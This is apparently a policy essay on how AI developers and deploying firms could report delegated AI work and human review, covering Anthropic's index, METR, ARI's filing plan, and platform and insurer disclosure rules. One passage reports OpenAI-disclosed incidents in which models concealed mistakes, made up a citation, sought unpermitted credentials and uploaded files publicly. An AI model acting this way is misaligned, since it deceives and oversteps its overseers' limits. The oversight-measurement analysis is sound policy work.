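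Anthropic's employees seem to be relying partly on better tools. The share of interactive sessions spent on "meta-work" (setting up, directing and supervising AI systems) rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Some of this work is building software that shows what the agents are doing. Such software could let one person oversee much more work, or people could end up reading a dashboard instead of the work itself.

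The study also compared human and agent code on several signs of trouble, such as whether someone later corrected or deleted it, and found no difference. This is somewhat reassuring, and it is the study's closest equivalent to a count of escaped defects. However, code changes per engineer had grown fivefold in six months, so each engineer had far more code to monitor and may have noticed fewer of its errors. The researchers accept that their indicators miss some aspects of quality.

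Researchers who publish such a study voluntarily, instead of filling in a form, can choose what to measure. A regulator drafting a list of required statistics might well have asked for agent hours, but probably wouldn't have thought to ask how long it would take employees to read everything their agents wrote. Researchers inside the company could pursue that question because they had the session records and could talk to the staff.

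### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's figures on its agents come closer to measuring human involvement than Anthropic's index does, because they show how often people stepped in during tasks that succeeded. Both companies drew on Epoch AI's work, but these figures can't show which company has delegated more, because a success rate can't be converted into a share of work.

In the same week as Anthropic's post, OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways, Scripps News reported. Among other things, the models concealed mistakes, made up a citation, sought credentials they had no permission to use and uploaded files to the public internet. OpenAI also released a framework for investigating and reporting such incidents, and described the effort as voluntary. Reports like these show what kinds of failure occur, which an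 automation index can't do. But readers can't tell much from six incidents about how common the failures are unless they know how much work people checked to find them.

Google is harder to compare. As an example of the company's openness, IFP cites its 2022 publication of detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's capabilities to its size, training data and training compute. That work has scientific value, but it doesn't show how much of Google's research is now done by AI or who checks the results.

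### Companies choose the definitions and can stop

The main objection to relying on developers is that a company that publishes voluntarily also decides what to count, and can stop when the numbers become awkward. IFP's own history of the field supports this objection. It presents publication as a return to older norms, citing Google's scaling laws and the details of GPT-3's design, data and training that OpenAI published in 2020. Companies abandoned those norms without having to break any rule.

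It isn't clear which way a company would want to skew its figures. A high level of automation might impress investors but alarm regulators, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026. A low review share would appeal to neither group, so companies would probably be slowest to publish that figure. The figures published so far fit this expectation, although the reason may only be that review is harder to measure.

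In response, Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that they can verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the index. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company believes any developer could reproduce the index with third-party validation. Using an outside group's scale also helps, because Anthropic can't quietly redefine "leads" without departing from a published definition.

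An early test of outside access gave mixed results. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and published its findings in November 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The evaluators were thus willing to disagree publicly with Anthropic, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

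Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the risks. He may well be right, but his argument is hard to reconcile with IFP's view that the sensitivity is manageable. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Any company that invites outside evaluators could offer the same terms, so that readers would know how much they were taking on trust.

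Outside evaluators can't force a company to keep publishing. Publishing regularly makes stopping more conspicuous, because journalists and investors who expected the figures would ask why they were missing. But embarrassment is a weak sanction, and a company would probably stop if it expected publishing the figures to hurt it more than withholding them.

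## The case for compulsory filings with a government

If the law requires a developer to report, the developer can't stop when its figures become awkward. The requirement also covers developers that would never have published anything voluntarily, and every developer has to use the same definitions. Officials can ask for details that a company would refuse to make public, as long as they keep them confidential. OpenAI, itself a developer, wants reporting to be a legal duty.

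Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a detailed plan for compulsory filings with a government in August 2026. In *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, Rocco linked the release to recent cyber incidents involving AI at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In late October, DiMolfetta reported on an ARI framework that has the same aim and may be a later version of the plan.

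In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that companies' voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They also complained that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which the companies lost control of unreleased models. A filing duty would only partly fix that, because a company willing to hide an incident might also file a false number. It would then be breaking the law, though, which it usually isn't when it stays silent.

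### Why ARI singles out AI research

Under the blueprint, each large developer would publish a safety framework covering five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, AI systems that escape human control, and automated AI research. The federal government would set minimum standards for these frameworks and check whether developers follow them. Developers would also have to make regular filings, but only for automated AI research.

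ARI gives three reasons for compulsory filings. Automated research could speed up progress in every other risk area, so models might become dangerous faster than officials can update the standards. Human oversight of research shrinks as automation grows, which makes reporting harder to set up as the need for it rises. Filings would also provide evidence on whether automating AI research leads to runaway acceleration or to a feedback loop that stalls. Companies now hold most of that evidence and have reasons to keep it private.

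The claim about shrinking oversight is the least certain, since Chan and colleagues list several ways automation could make checking easier. But the case for filings doesn't depend on it, because if oversight is keeping up, the filings should show that.

The need for evidence seems the most persuasive reason, because even someone who thinks runaway acceleration is very unlikely should want the data. However, only officials would see most of it. The public would get an annual government report of combined figures and developers' summaries in one category. Researchers who debate the question in public would struggle to learn much from totals for a handful of companies.

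### Which developers would file

A developer would have to file if it had trained, or started training, a model that uses at least 10²⁶ computing operations and had spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. A chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would take about 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 such chips would take about 29 days.

Requiring both conditions keeps the list short. A company that spends $300 million a year training many smaller models would not have to file. Neither would one that trained a huge model two years ago and now only sells access to it.

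The rule could also miss a company that automates most of its research. Such a company might rent another developer's agents, use them to design a more efficient model, and train that model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, all without ever filing. ARI acknowledges that computing power is an imperfect stand-in for capability. The regulator would review the threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually adopt a definition based on what models can do, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body.

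The blueprint also treats a developer's internal use of a model as deployment. This is essential for statistics on delegated research, because a developer can use a new model to build its successor months before any customer sees it. A law that covered only released products would miss much of that work.

### What a filing would contain

Every quarter, developers would report the share of computing power they devote to autonomous work in each of four categories of research and development. ARI names only one of them, which combines safety, evaluation and oversight. Congress would write the broad categories into law and leave subcategories, measurement rules and deadlines to the regulator.

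ARI prefers computing power as a measure because an outsider can audit it. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many hours a researcher would have needed for the same work, but only as a supplement. This ranking is sensible because a computing log is easier to verify than such an estimate.

Even an auditable measure needs a careful definition. Suppose one category uses 1,000 units of computing power in a quarter. Running the agents takes 50 units, experiments that the agents designed and started take 450, and experiments that people designed take 500. The autonomous share is 5% if it covers only running the agents, and 50% if it also includes the experiments the agents started. A developer that wanted to look cautious would choose the lower figure, and its logs would support it. The regulator could avoid the problem by asking for both figures.

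Each filing would also give the review-sampling rate (ARI's name for the review share) and describe human review against a fixed test of meaningful oversight. ARI's plan would therefore collect figures on both delegation and review from the same company for the same period.

Between quarterly filings, a developer would have four business days to report a material change in its research automation. The report would give auditable measures of the change and list any responses the change triggered under the developer's safety framework. ARI borrowed this arrangement from the rules on what listed companies must tell investors.

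The four days would start when the developer discovers the change. A developer that calculates its figures only at the end of each quarter would rarely discover a change before then, so it might never have to make a material-change filing. The regulator could close this loophole by requiring developers to calculate the main figures every week or month, even if they file them only quarterly.

### The test of meaningful oversight

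A review-sampling rate doesn't show how carefully people looked, so ARI would also have developers report on conditions that include these four:

- People can intervene in an AI system's outputs or actions before these feed into wider research, and they do intervene.
- The volume and speed of the outputs still allow a supervisor to assess each distinct action properly.
- The supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe.
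- The review procedures ensure that people have material control over the system's decisions.

A large developer would probably fail the condition on volume and speed if the regulator read it literally. Anthropic's agents on one internal platform made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Reviewing each for ten seconds would take about 2.8 million hours, or a month of full-time work for more than 17,000 people. There would be far less to review if the regulator counted each finished piece of work as one action. ARI's blueprint doesn't specify what counts as one action, and the definition may determine whether any leading developer can meet the condition.

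This condition is also in some tension with the review-sampling rate. Reporting a rate makes sense only if people sometimes review less than everything, yet the condition refers to each distinct action. The two are compatible if the condition concerns whether a supervisor *could* properly assess any given action and the rate measures how often someone did. In Chan and colleagues' terms, the condition would then measure capacity, and the rate would be part of achievement.

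### A reviewer who approves everything in seconds

Suppose a proper review of an AI-written code change takes 15 minutes, but a reviewer looks at every change for eight seconds and approves it. The review-sampling rate is 100% if any look counts as an examination. The table applies ARI's conditions to this reviewer under heavy and light loads.

| Condition | 500 changes a day | 20 changes a day |
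|---|---|---|
| People can and do intervene | Can, but never does | Can, but never does |
| Volume and speed allow proper assessment | No: proper review would take 125 hours a day | Yes: proper review would take five hours a day |
| Enough information and resources | No: there are too few reviewers | Yes, if the logs and test results are available |
| Procedures ensure material control | On paper only | On paper only |

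The heavily loaded reviewer clearly fails. A regulator could establish this from the number of changes and reviewers, without asking the reviewers how carefully they read.

The reviewer with 20 changes a day is harder to judge. This person has the time, information and authority to do the job but doesn't do it. The case for failing this reviewer depends on the words "do" and "ensure" in the conditions. The company could reply, perhaps truthfully, that the reviewer never intervened because nothing was wrong, and that no change went ahead without human approval.

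The company could settle this by planting faulty changes among the real ones, with a safeguard to stop them from going into use. If the reviewer approved all 50 planted changes, the excuse that nothing was wrong would no longer work. Even a reviewer who caught only one fault in ten would have about a 0.5% chance of missing all 50. Chan and colleagues propose sabotage tests that use the same idea but test a company's whole system of oversight rather than one person's attention.

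Each filing should include the median time per review, the share of outputs that reviewers rejected or changed, and the share of planted faults they caught. This would be better than setting a minimum review time, because reviewers could leave a change open on the screen while they did something else, and eight seconds may be plenty for a corrected typo. The blueprint doesn't list these three figures, but the regulator could probably require them, since ARI would let it write the measurement rules.

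### Lighter proposals from METR, CSET and the Institute for Progress

METR's comment on the AI Action Plan, *Response to Request for Information* (2025), explains why a developer might reduce oversight even if nobody there wants to. Once AI systems can finish tasks without people, removing people saves money and time. METR expected this to give organisations a strong incentive to do so, which could quickly leave humans out of critical decisions.

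METR made a much milder recommendation than ARI. It suggested that the government request data on research automation from leading developers, or give them incentives to publish it. Its example was the ratio of research spending on computing to research spending on labour. A finance department could calculate this in an afternoon, but the ratio has the same weakness as Chan and colleagues' capital share. It doubles whether a company doubles its computing budget or gets rid of half its researchers, although losing the researchers would do far more damage to the company's ability to check AI's work.

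METR recommended that the government prepare to require reports of training runs and deployments above a certain scale, but it didn't ask for any figures on human review. It thought existing agencies could carry out all its proposals without an entirely new regulatory framework, which is an advantage over a plan that needs an act of Congress.

CSET's January 2026 workshop report is less specific. It argues that well-designed transparency measures could give policymakers better evidence on AI research automation, much of which they now see only when companies choose to release it.

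IFP proposes a narrower legal requirement. In its second recommendation, it asks Congress to require developers to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, but it would leave reporting of automation statistics voluntary. A developer might therefore have to explain its policy on human review but not report how much review took place.

This fits poorly with another part of IFP's plan. Fist and colleagues want policymakers to identify the kinds of automated research that are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff towards safety work or towards applying existing AI. Officials can't tell whether a company has crossed a threshold without reliable information from inside it. IFP could answer that officials might set thresholds using capability tests, which they can run themselves.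 That would work for thresholds based on what a model can do, but not for thresholds based on how a company uses it.

However, IFP's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, gives a reason for caution. Its five criteria include that government action should cost little if the risks prove unlikely and should avoid creating regulatory machinery that somebody is likely to misuse. ARI's plan does fairly well on cost because it covers so few companies, and the whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

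A more serious concern is that officials could misuse the filings. ARI itself complains that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of new models on unspecified criteria. ARI thinks clear rules would prevent such ad hoc intervention, but a developer might reasonably worry about giving its most sensitive figures to the same officials before the rules had been shown to restrain them.

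### What existing law requires

None of the laws on AI developers in California, New York, Illinois or the EU specifically requires developers to report how much work they delegate to AI or how much of it people review. The laws mostly require developers to describe their safety policies and report things that have gone wrong.

Tam describes the state laws in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It also contains the closest equivalent to ARI's quarterly filing. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. A developer could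 include its review share in that summary but isn't required to.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and likewise relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. Those auditors might well look at review records if a developer's framework promised, for example, that a person would check every change to its training code. Without a promise about review, they would have little reason to measure how much review took place.

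Connecticut has a narrower law on internal channels for reporting risks and on protection for whistleblowers, according to Tam. Protected employees could report problems that review statistics miss, such as a colleague who approves everything unread while the review share is 100%.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and document how they trained their models. The European Commission can demand more information when it checks compliance. It might use that power to get review figures from one company, but this wouldn't produce regular figures that anyone could compare over time. The Act's separate rules on human oversight apply to listed high-risk uses such as hiring, and the list doesn't include a developer's use of agents to write its own research code.

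California may soon go further. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from the outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, that would let the state cap the computing power a company devotes to having AI do AI research. Newsom's successor has pledged to pursue them, but none of them is law, and the legislature was due to return on 7 December 2026. To enforce a cap, the state would need almost the same measurement as ARI's share of computing power for autonomous work, and it would have to decide whether experiments started by agents count towards the limit.

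### What the federal proposals would add

By early December 2026, three substantial bills on frontier AI were before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of model evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models.

Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations to do the checking. These organisations might examine a developer's review practices, but Hashim and colleagues mention no requirement in either bill to file regular figures on delegation or review.

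The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closest to ARI's aims. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or how much it puts into developing frontier models. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

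The SAFE AI Act and ARI's filings would complement each other well. An official can't enforce a level of oversight that nobody measures, and the review-sampling rate and the four conditions would be a starting point for measuring it. Evaluators inside the company could also watch reviewers at work and test them with planted faults, which would be a better check on a reviewer who spends eight seconds on a review than any number the company filed about itself.

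Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, it would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of at least $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and a federal court in Washington would have to agree. A collapse in human review would not meet this standard by itself.

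Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Anthropic defended the policies as sensible but soon agreed to revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for stronger legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the outline included independent evaluators with access like that of employees, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successors. Anyone enforcing the wait would need to know which model had done which research. Developers would therefore have to keep detailed records of delegated work, even if the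 law did not require them to report a total.

Several other proposals deal with disclosure more directly, although disclosure can mean many things.

- Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported on a Senate bill from September 2026 that would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The FTC has long experience of punishing companies for deceptive claims, which would be useful if a developer exaggerated its human review. Its powers would add little to the statistics unless the requirements covered delegation and review.
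- A House bill from March 2026, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the FTC set standards for what developers report. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) listed training data, training methods and the collection of user data as examples. These concern how a company made a model, and say nothing about who checks the work the model then does.
- DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page House draft that would make frontier developers disclose information about their models and undergo a form of third-party audit.
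- Under Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act, executives would sign quarterly certifications of safety and compliance under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). This matches ARI's timetable and puts more personal pressure on executives. But a certificate that everything is in order doesn't show whether review is getting thinner from one quarter to the next.

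Jay Clayton leads the White House task force on advanced AI. He chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, so he knows the kind of filings that ARI wants to adapt. The task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues reported. The auditors could compare a developer's claims about human review with its logs. But unless the task force also tells developers which figures to produce, each auditor may check something different.

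### Votes and timing

A federal filing duty faces two obstacles, the president's veto and the time it takes to put a law into effect. Donald Trump has dismissed warnings about AI taking over as a hoax and rejected calls for regulation, as Truthout reported. From January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes. Supporters would therefore need many Republican votes, but the SAFE AI Act so far has one Republican sponsor.

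Most of that bill's measures would take effect after 18 months. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Wiblin thinks rules on AI systems building their successors need to be in place within nine months. Many people would consider that timetable too pessimistic, but even on a slower timetable, the first filings could arrive after the change they were meant to track.

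ARI's plan would also take time, because a regulator would have to write the measurement rules before developers could file comparable figures. Congress could reduce the harm from this delay by requiring developers to keep records of delegated work and human review from the day the law passed. Once the regulator had settled the definitions, it could use those records to calculate figures for the months before filings began, which nobody could reconstruct otherwise.

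## The case for reports from firms that use AI

ARI's filing duty would cover only a handful of AI developers. Banks, insurers, hospitals, social media platforms and public bodies also delegate work to AI. When they check that work badly, the people harmed are often outsiders, such as a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment. The argument for reports from deploying firms is that most delegated work happens in such organizations, so figures from developers alone would omit it.

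That is probably right, though nobody seems to have measured how the work divides. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million records of moderation decisions that eight platforms sent to an EU database in the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions on one internal platform in a month, but comparing the counts can't settle the question because an agent's decision may be one small step in a longer task, while a moderation decision can take down somebody's post or close their account.

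Complaints also provide a check on deploying firms' figures, because people outside the firm receive many of the AI outputs. For example, a customer can appeal against a refused insurance claim. Developers mostly lack this check, since no customer sees a faulty change to their training code.

### Telling investors

Listed companies already report to their investors, so one option is to include information about AI in those reports. Strauss and colleagues, writing for the Social Science Research Council in October 2025, proposed two additions to the forms that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The first is a new item on Form 8-K, which companies file within four business days of certain important events. It would cover AI incidents that meaningfully affect the business, such as a model mispricing loans. The second is a section in the annual report, Form 10-K,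 on how the company uses AI, who oversees it, what the main risks are, and how the company tests and monitors its systems.

Companies would also watch for warning signs that might call for an 8-K, such as an unusual change in loan refusals, credit losses or the share of fraud that the company detects. These signs could expose poor checking indirectly. If a bank's AI suddenly refused twice as many loans, somebody would have to ask why. But if the AI kept refusing loans at the usual rate, the bank could stop checking its decisions altogether without changing any of these numbers, even though the AI might be refusing the wrong people.

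The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, a panel that advises the agency on investors' interests, made a similar proposal two months later. The SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025) recorded 14 members in favour, two against and two abstaining. According to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the committee wants companies to do three things:

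- define what they mean by "artificial intelligence"
- disclose how the board oversees AI, if it does
- report separately on how AI affects internal operations and customers, where those effects are material.

Neither proposal covers the number or share of AI outputs that people review. A bank's directors could oversee AI by discussing it every quarter while nobody at the bank read any of the AI's loan decisions. The committee's request about internal operations might be more revealing because it includes job cuts. If an insurer disclosed that it had replaced half its claims staff with AI, investors could at least infer that fewer people were left to check claims.

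The SEC's leaders don't want new rules of this kind. Its chair, Paul Atkins, told the committee that existing rules already make companies disclose whatever is material about AI, and he again rejected disclosure "checklists" in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* (2026). Commissioner Hester Peirce feared that a rule on board oversight "could nudge companies to set up a superfluous AI oversight function", according to The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025). Her worry applies even more strongly to reporting the share of AI work that humans review, because a firm could raise that share cheaply by paying people to click "approve".

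Even an SEC that was keen on AI disclosure would be limited by materiality, the test of whether a reasonable shareholder would probably consider the information important. Suppose an insurer's AI wrongly refuses 20,000 claims worth $300 each. The insurer saves $6 million, which is about 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The refusals matter a great deal to many of the patients, but shareholders would have little reason to care unless a lawsuit or a scandal followed. Investor disclosure also misses companies that have stayed private, as well as public bodies and charitable hospitals, which have no shareholders. Strauss and colleagues would tighten the rules that let large companies stay private, but public bodies and charitable hospitals would still not be covered.

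### Platforms and the EU's Digital Services Act

A regulator that oversees one industry can ask about harm to customers whether or not the harm affects profits. The most developed example is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires online platforms to report on their moderation, meaning their decisions to remove or restrict what users post. Three of its duties directly concern delegation and review.

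- Whenever a platform restricts content because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules, it must send a "statement of reasons" to a public database without undue delay. The statement must disclose any use of automated means.
- At least once a year, a platform must publish a report on its moderation. The European Commission lists the contents, which include how many pieces of content the platform took down and the accuracy and error rate of its automated systems.
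- Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish twice a year and break down accuracy by each official EU language. Their reports also include figures on human moderators.

All platforms now have to use a common template, and the first reports in that format came out in early 2026. Snap, which runs Snapchat, used it for its *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026) and published separate data files on automated means, human resources and appeals.

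TikTok's latest report covers the first half of 2026. According to Social Media Today, the company removed about 104 million uploads in the EU for breaking its rules. Automated systems removed 94.1% of them, or about 98 million, without human review. TikTok had 3,738 human moderators covering the EU, 64 more than in the previous half-year but 41% fewer than the 6,354 it reported in October 2024.

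No other scheme in force seems to come as close to publishing a review share. Readers learn what share of one kind of AI decision went ahead without human involvement, how many people were available to check, and how often the company thinks its systems are wrong. The breakdown of moderators by language is also some evidence of their competence, because someone who can't read German can't properly judge a German post. Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok had 597 German-language moderators, down from 837 a year earlier. For an insurer, the equivalent would be the number of reviewing doctors in each specialty.

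The removal figures still leave out much of the moderators' work. They don't show how many uploads a person examined and left up, or how many removals a person examined after the user appealed. There is also no figure for how long a moderator spends on each upload.

### What researchers found in the platforms' figures

Trujillo and colleagues checked the first reports in the common format against the database for the eight platforms. Most of the reported accuracy figures were close to perfect, but some of them mean very little. For example, YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' content was 98.9% accurate but had a recall of 0.15%, meaning that it caught 0.15% of the rule-breaking content.

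A moderation system can be highly accurate overall and still miss most violations. Suppose 10,000 posts in a million break the rules, and a system catches 15 of them and wrongly flags two harmless ones. It misses 9,985 violations, yet it is right about 99% of the posts because nearly all of them were harmless and it left them alone. Facebook rounded its accuracy to 100% while reporting that it caught 52% of violations. A regulator that asks for an error rate therefore has to specify which errors it means.

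Precision, the share of flagged content that broke the rules, is more useful to someone worried about wrongful removals. TikTok put its precision at 97.6% for the second half of 2025. If that rate held for the first half of 2026, about 2.3 million of its 98 million automated removals in the EU would have been mistakes.

Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

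The counts were worse. The table compares how many decisions some platforms reported taking on their own initiative under their own rules. Trujillo and colleagues say the two columns should in principle match.

| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
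| YouTube (excluding advertisements) | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The platforms also contradicted themselves about human involvement. Pinterest labelled 99% of its decisions in the database as partly automated, which implies that a person took part, but in its report it described a very high share as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but labelled none of their database entries as fully automated. X marked practically all of its entries as involving no automation, which would mean that people reviewed everything, and as decided on the day the user posted. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible.

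These are serious failings in a legally binding scheme with a common template, but outsiders could find them only because the EU collects the same information twice, once for each decision and once in total. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents such cross-checks as one purpose of the new format. If X had filed only a summary, its claims about human moderation would have been much harder to doubt.

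Appeals provide another check. The European Commission reported that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own procedures. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so this figure isn't the error rate for all moderation decisions. Independent dispute bodies, which users can turn to instead of going to court, overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*.

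TikTok's worldwide figures suggest how appeals can test a company's claims about its own errors. allAfrica's *Kenya* reported that TikTok removed 188.3 million videos in the second quarter of 2026 and reinstated about 6.3 million of them, or 3.3%, after appeals. That is higher than the 2.4% error rate implied by TikTok's precision figure for the EU, even though many people whose videos TikTok wrongly removed presumably never appealed. The two numbers cover different places and periods, so they don't prove that TikTok understated its errors, but a regulator with the underlying records could check whether it did.

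The largest platforms also undergo yearly outside audits, and auditors sometimes reject a company's account of itself. Scott and Jahangir (2026) noted in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub's auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. They also warned that the documents don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

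### Health insurers and the 1.2-second review

US state regulators have begun to collect figures on AI in health insurance. They first surveyed insurers, and 93 insurers in 16 states responded, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Several states then passed laws in 2026 on AI in claims decisions, including prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to cover a treatment.

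Two of these laws require insurers to report regularly how many requests they refuse, according to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026). In Washington, insurers must tell the state's insurance commissioner how many prior authorisation requests they denied with the aid of AI. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* describes this reporting as annual. In Maryland, insurers must report every quarter how many adverse decisions they made, what type of service each concerned, and whether they used AI or another software tool. If an insurer's adverse decisions rise significantly, Maryland's commissioner can investigate, which is close to a trigger except that the investigation is optional.

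Utah will require insurers to publish their approval and denial statistics from January 2027, according to *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* from Becker's. Insurers will also have to disclose whether they use AI to review requests. Patients and journalists will be able to examine this information, but they will soon learn little from a yes-or-no answer about AI if every insurer answers yes.

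None of these counts measures human review. The states instead prohibit leaving certain decisions to AI alone. In Washington, for example, only a licensed or otherwise qualified health professional may refuse a prior authorisation request, and AI can't be the sole basis for the refusal. On paper, the share of refusals that humans review should therefore always be 100%.

A case at the insurer Cigna shows how little that can mean. In 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected through a system called PxDx, a rate of 3,000 claims an hour. Cigna disputed the account. A form that recorded only whether a doctor had signed each refusal would have shown full human review.

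PxDx sorted claims in a way that didn't require AI in the modern sense. The weakness was in the human review, which would be just as empty if an AI system had picked out the claims. If Washington and Maryland asked for the median time per refusal and the share of refusals that patients overturned on appeal, they would have a good chance of spotting a similar practice. Insurers could probably supply both numbers from records they already keep.

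Two bills focus on records of individual decisions. Rhode Island Legislature's *H 7190* (2026) would require insurers to keep records of AI decisions for at least five years, including refusals in which AI was a substantial factor. A bill in the Louisiana Legislature would presume a refusal invalid if AI materially contributed to it, unless the insurer shows that someone reached the decision independently through documented clinical judgement. An insurer would struggle to show this for a decision that took 1.2 seconds. The Louisiana bill would give insurers a strong reason to create records from which a regulator could calculate statistics, though the bill itself wouldn't produce any.

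### Records under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require some firms that use AI to keep records relevant to human oversight, but the public will see very little of them. Article 26 covers the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and pricing life or health insurance. A firm that uses AI for one of these must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months if it controls them.

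Article 27 also requires public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders that score credit, and life and health insurers to assess the risks to people's fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must describe how human oversight will work, and the organisation must notify a regulator of the results. Public bodies must also register their use in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment. Most entries will be public, except those on policing, migration and border control. Private banks and insurers don't have to publish their assessments.

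None of this provides a review share. An assessment made before first use describes a plan, much like the permission lists Chan and colleagues propose. The logs could show what happened later, but the Act doesn't require firms to calculate anything from them, and if a regulator asked for them after a year, the firm might already have deleted the early ones.

### What counts as a decision

The main difficulty with reports from firms that use AI is that "a decision" means different things in different industries. Even within health insurance, two states have focused on different decisions. Washington counts denied requests, while Indiana's law addresses downcoding, in which an insurer pays a claim at the rate for a cheaper service. An insurer whose AI denied fewer requests but downcoded more claims would look more cautious in a count like Washington's, although patients and doctors might be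 no better off.

The problem grows when the industries have little in common. In each case below, a count of the easiest decisions to track would miss others that may do as much harm.

| Industry | Easy to count | Easy to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | Posts that AI removes | Harmful posts that AI leaves up |
| Health insurance | Requests that the insurer denies | Claims that it pays at a lower rate |
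| Banking | Loans that the bank refuses | Loans that it grants at a higher interest rate |
| Hospitals | Scans that AI flags for a doctor | Scans that AI marks as normal and no doctor reads |

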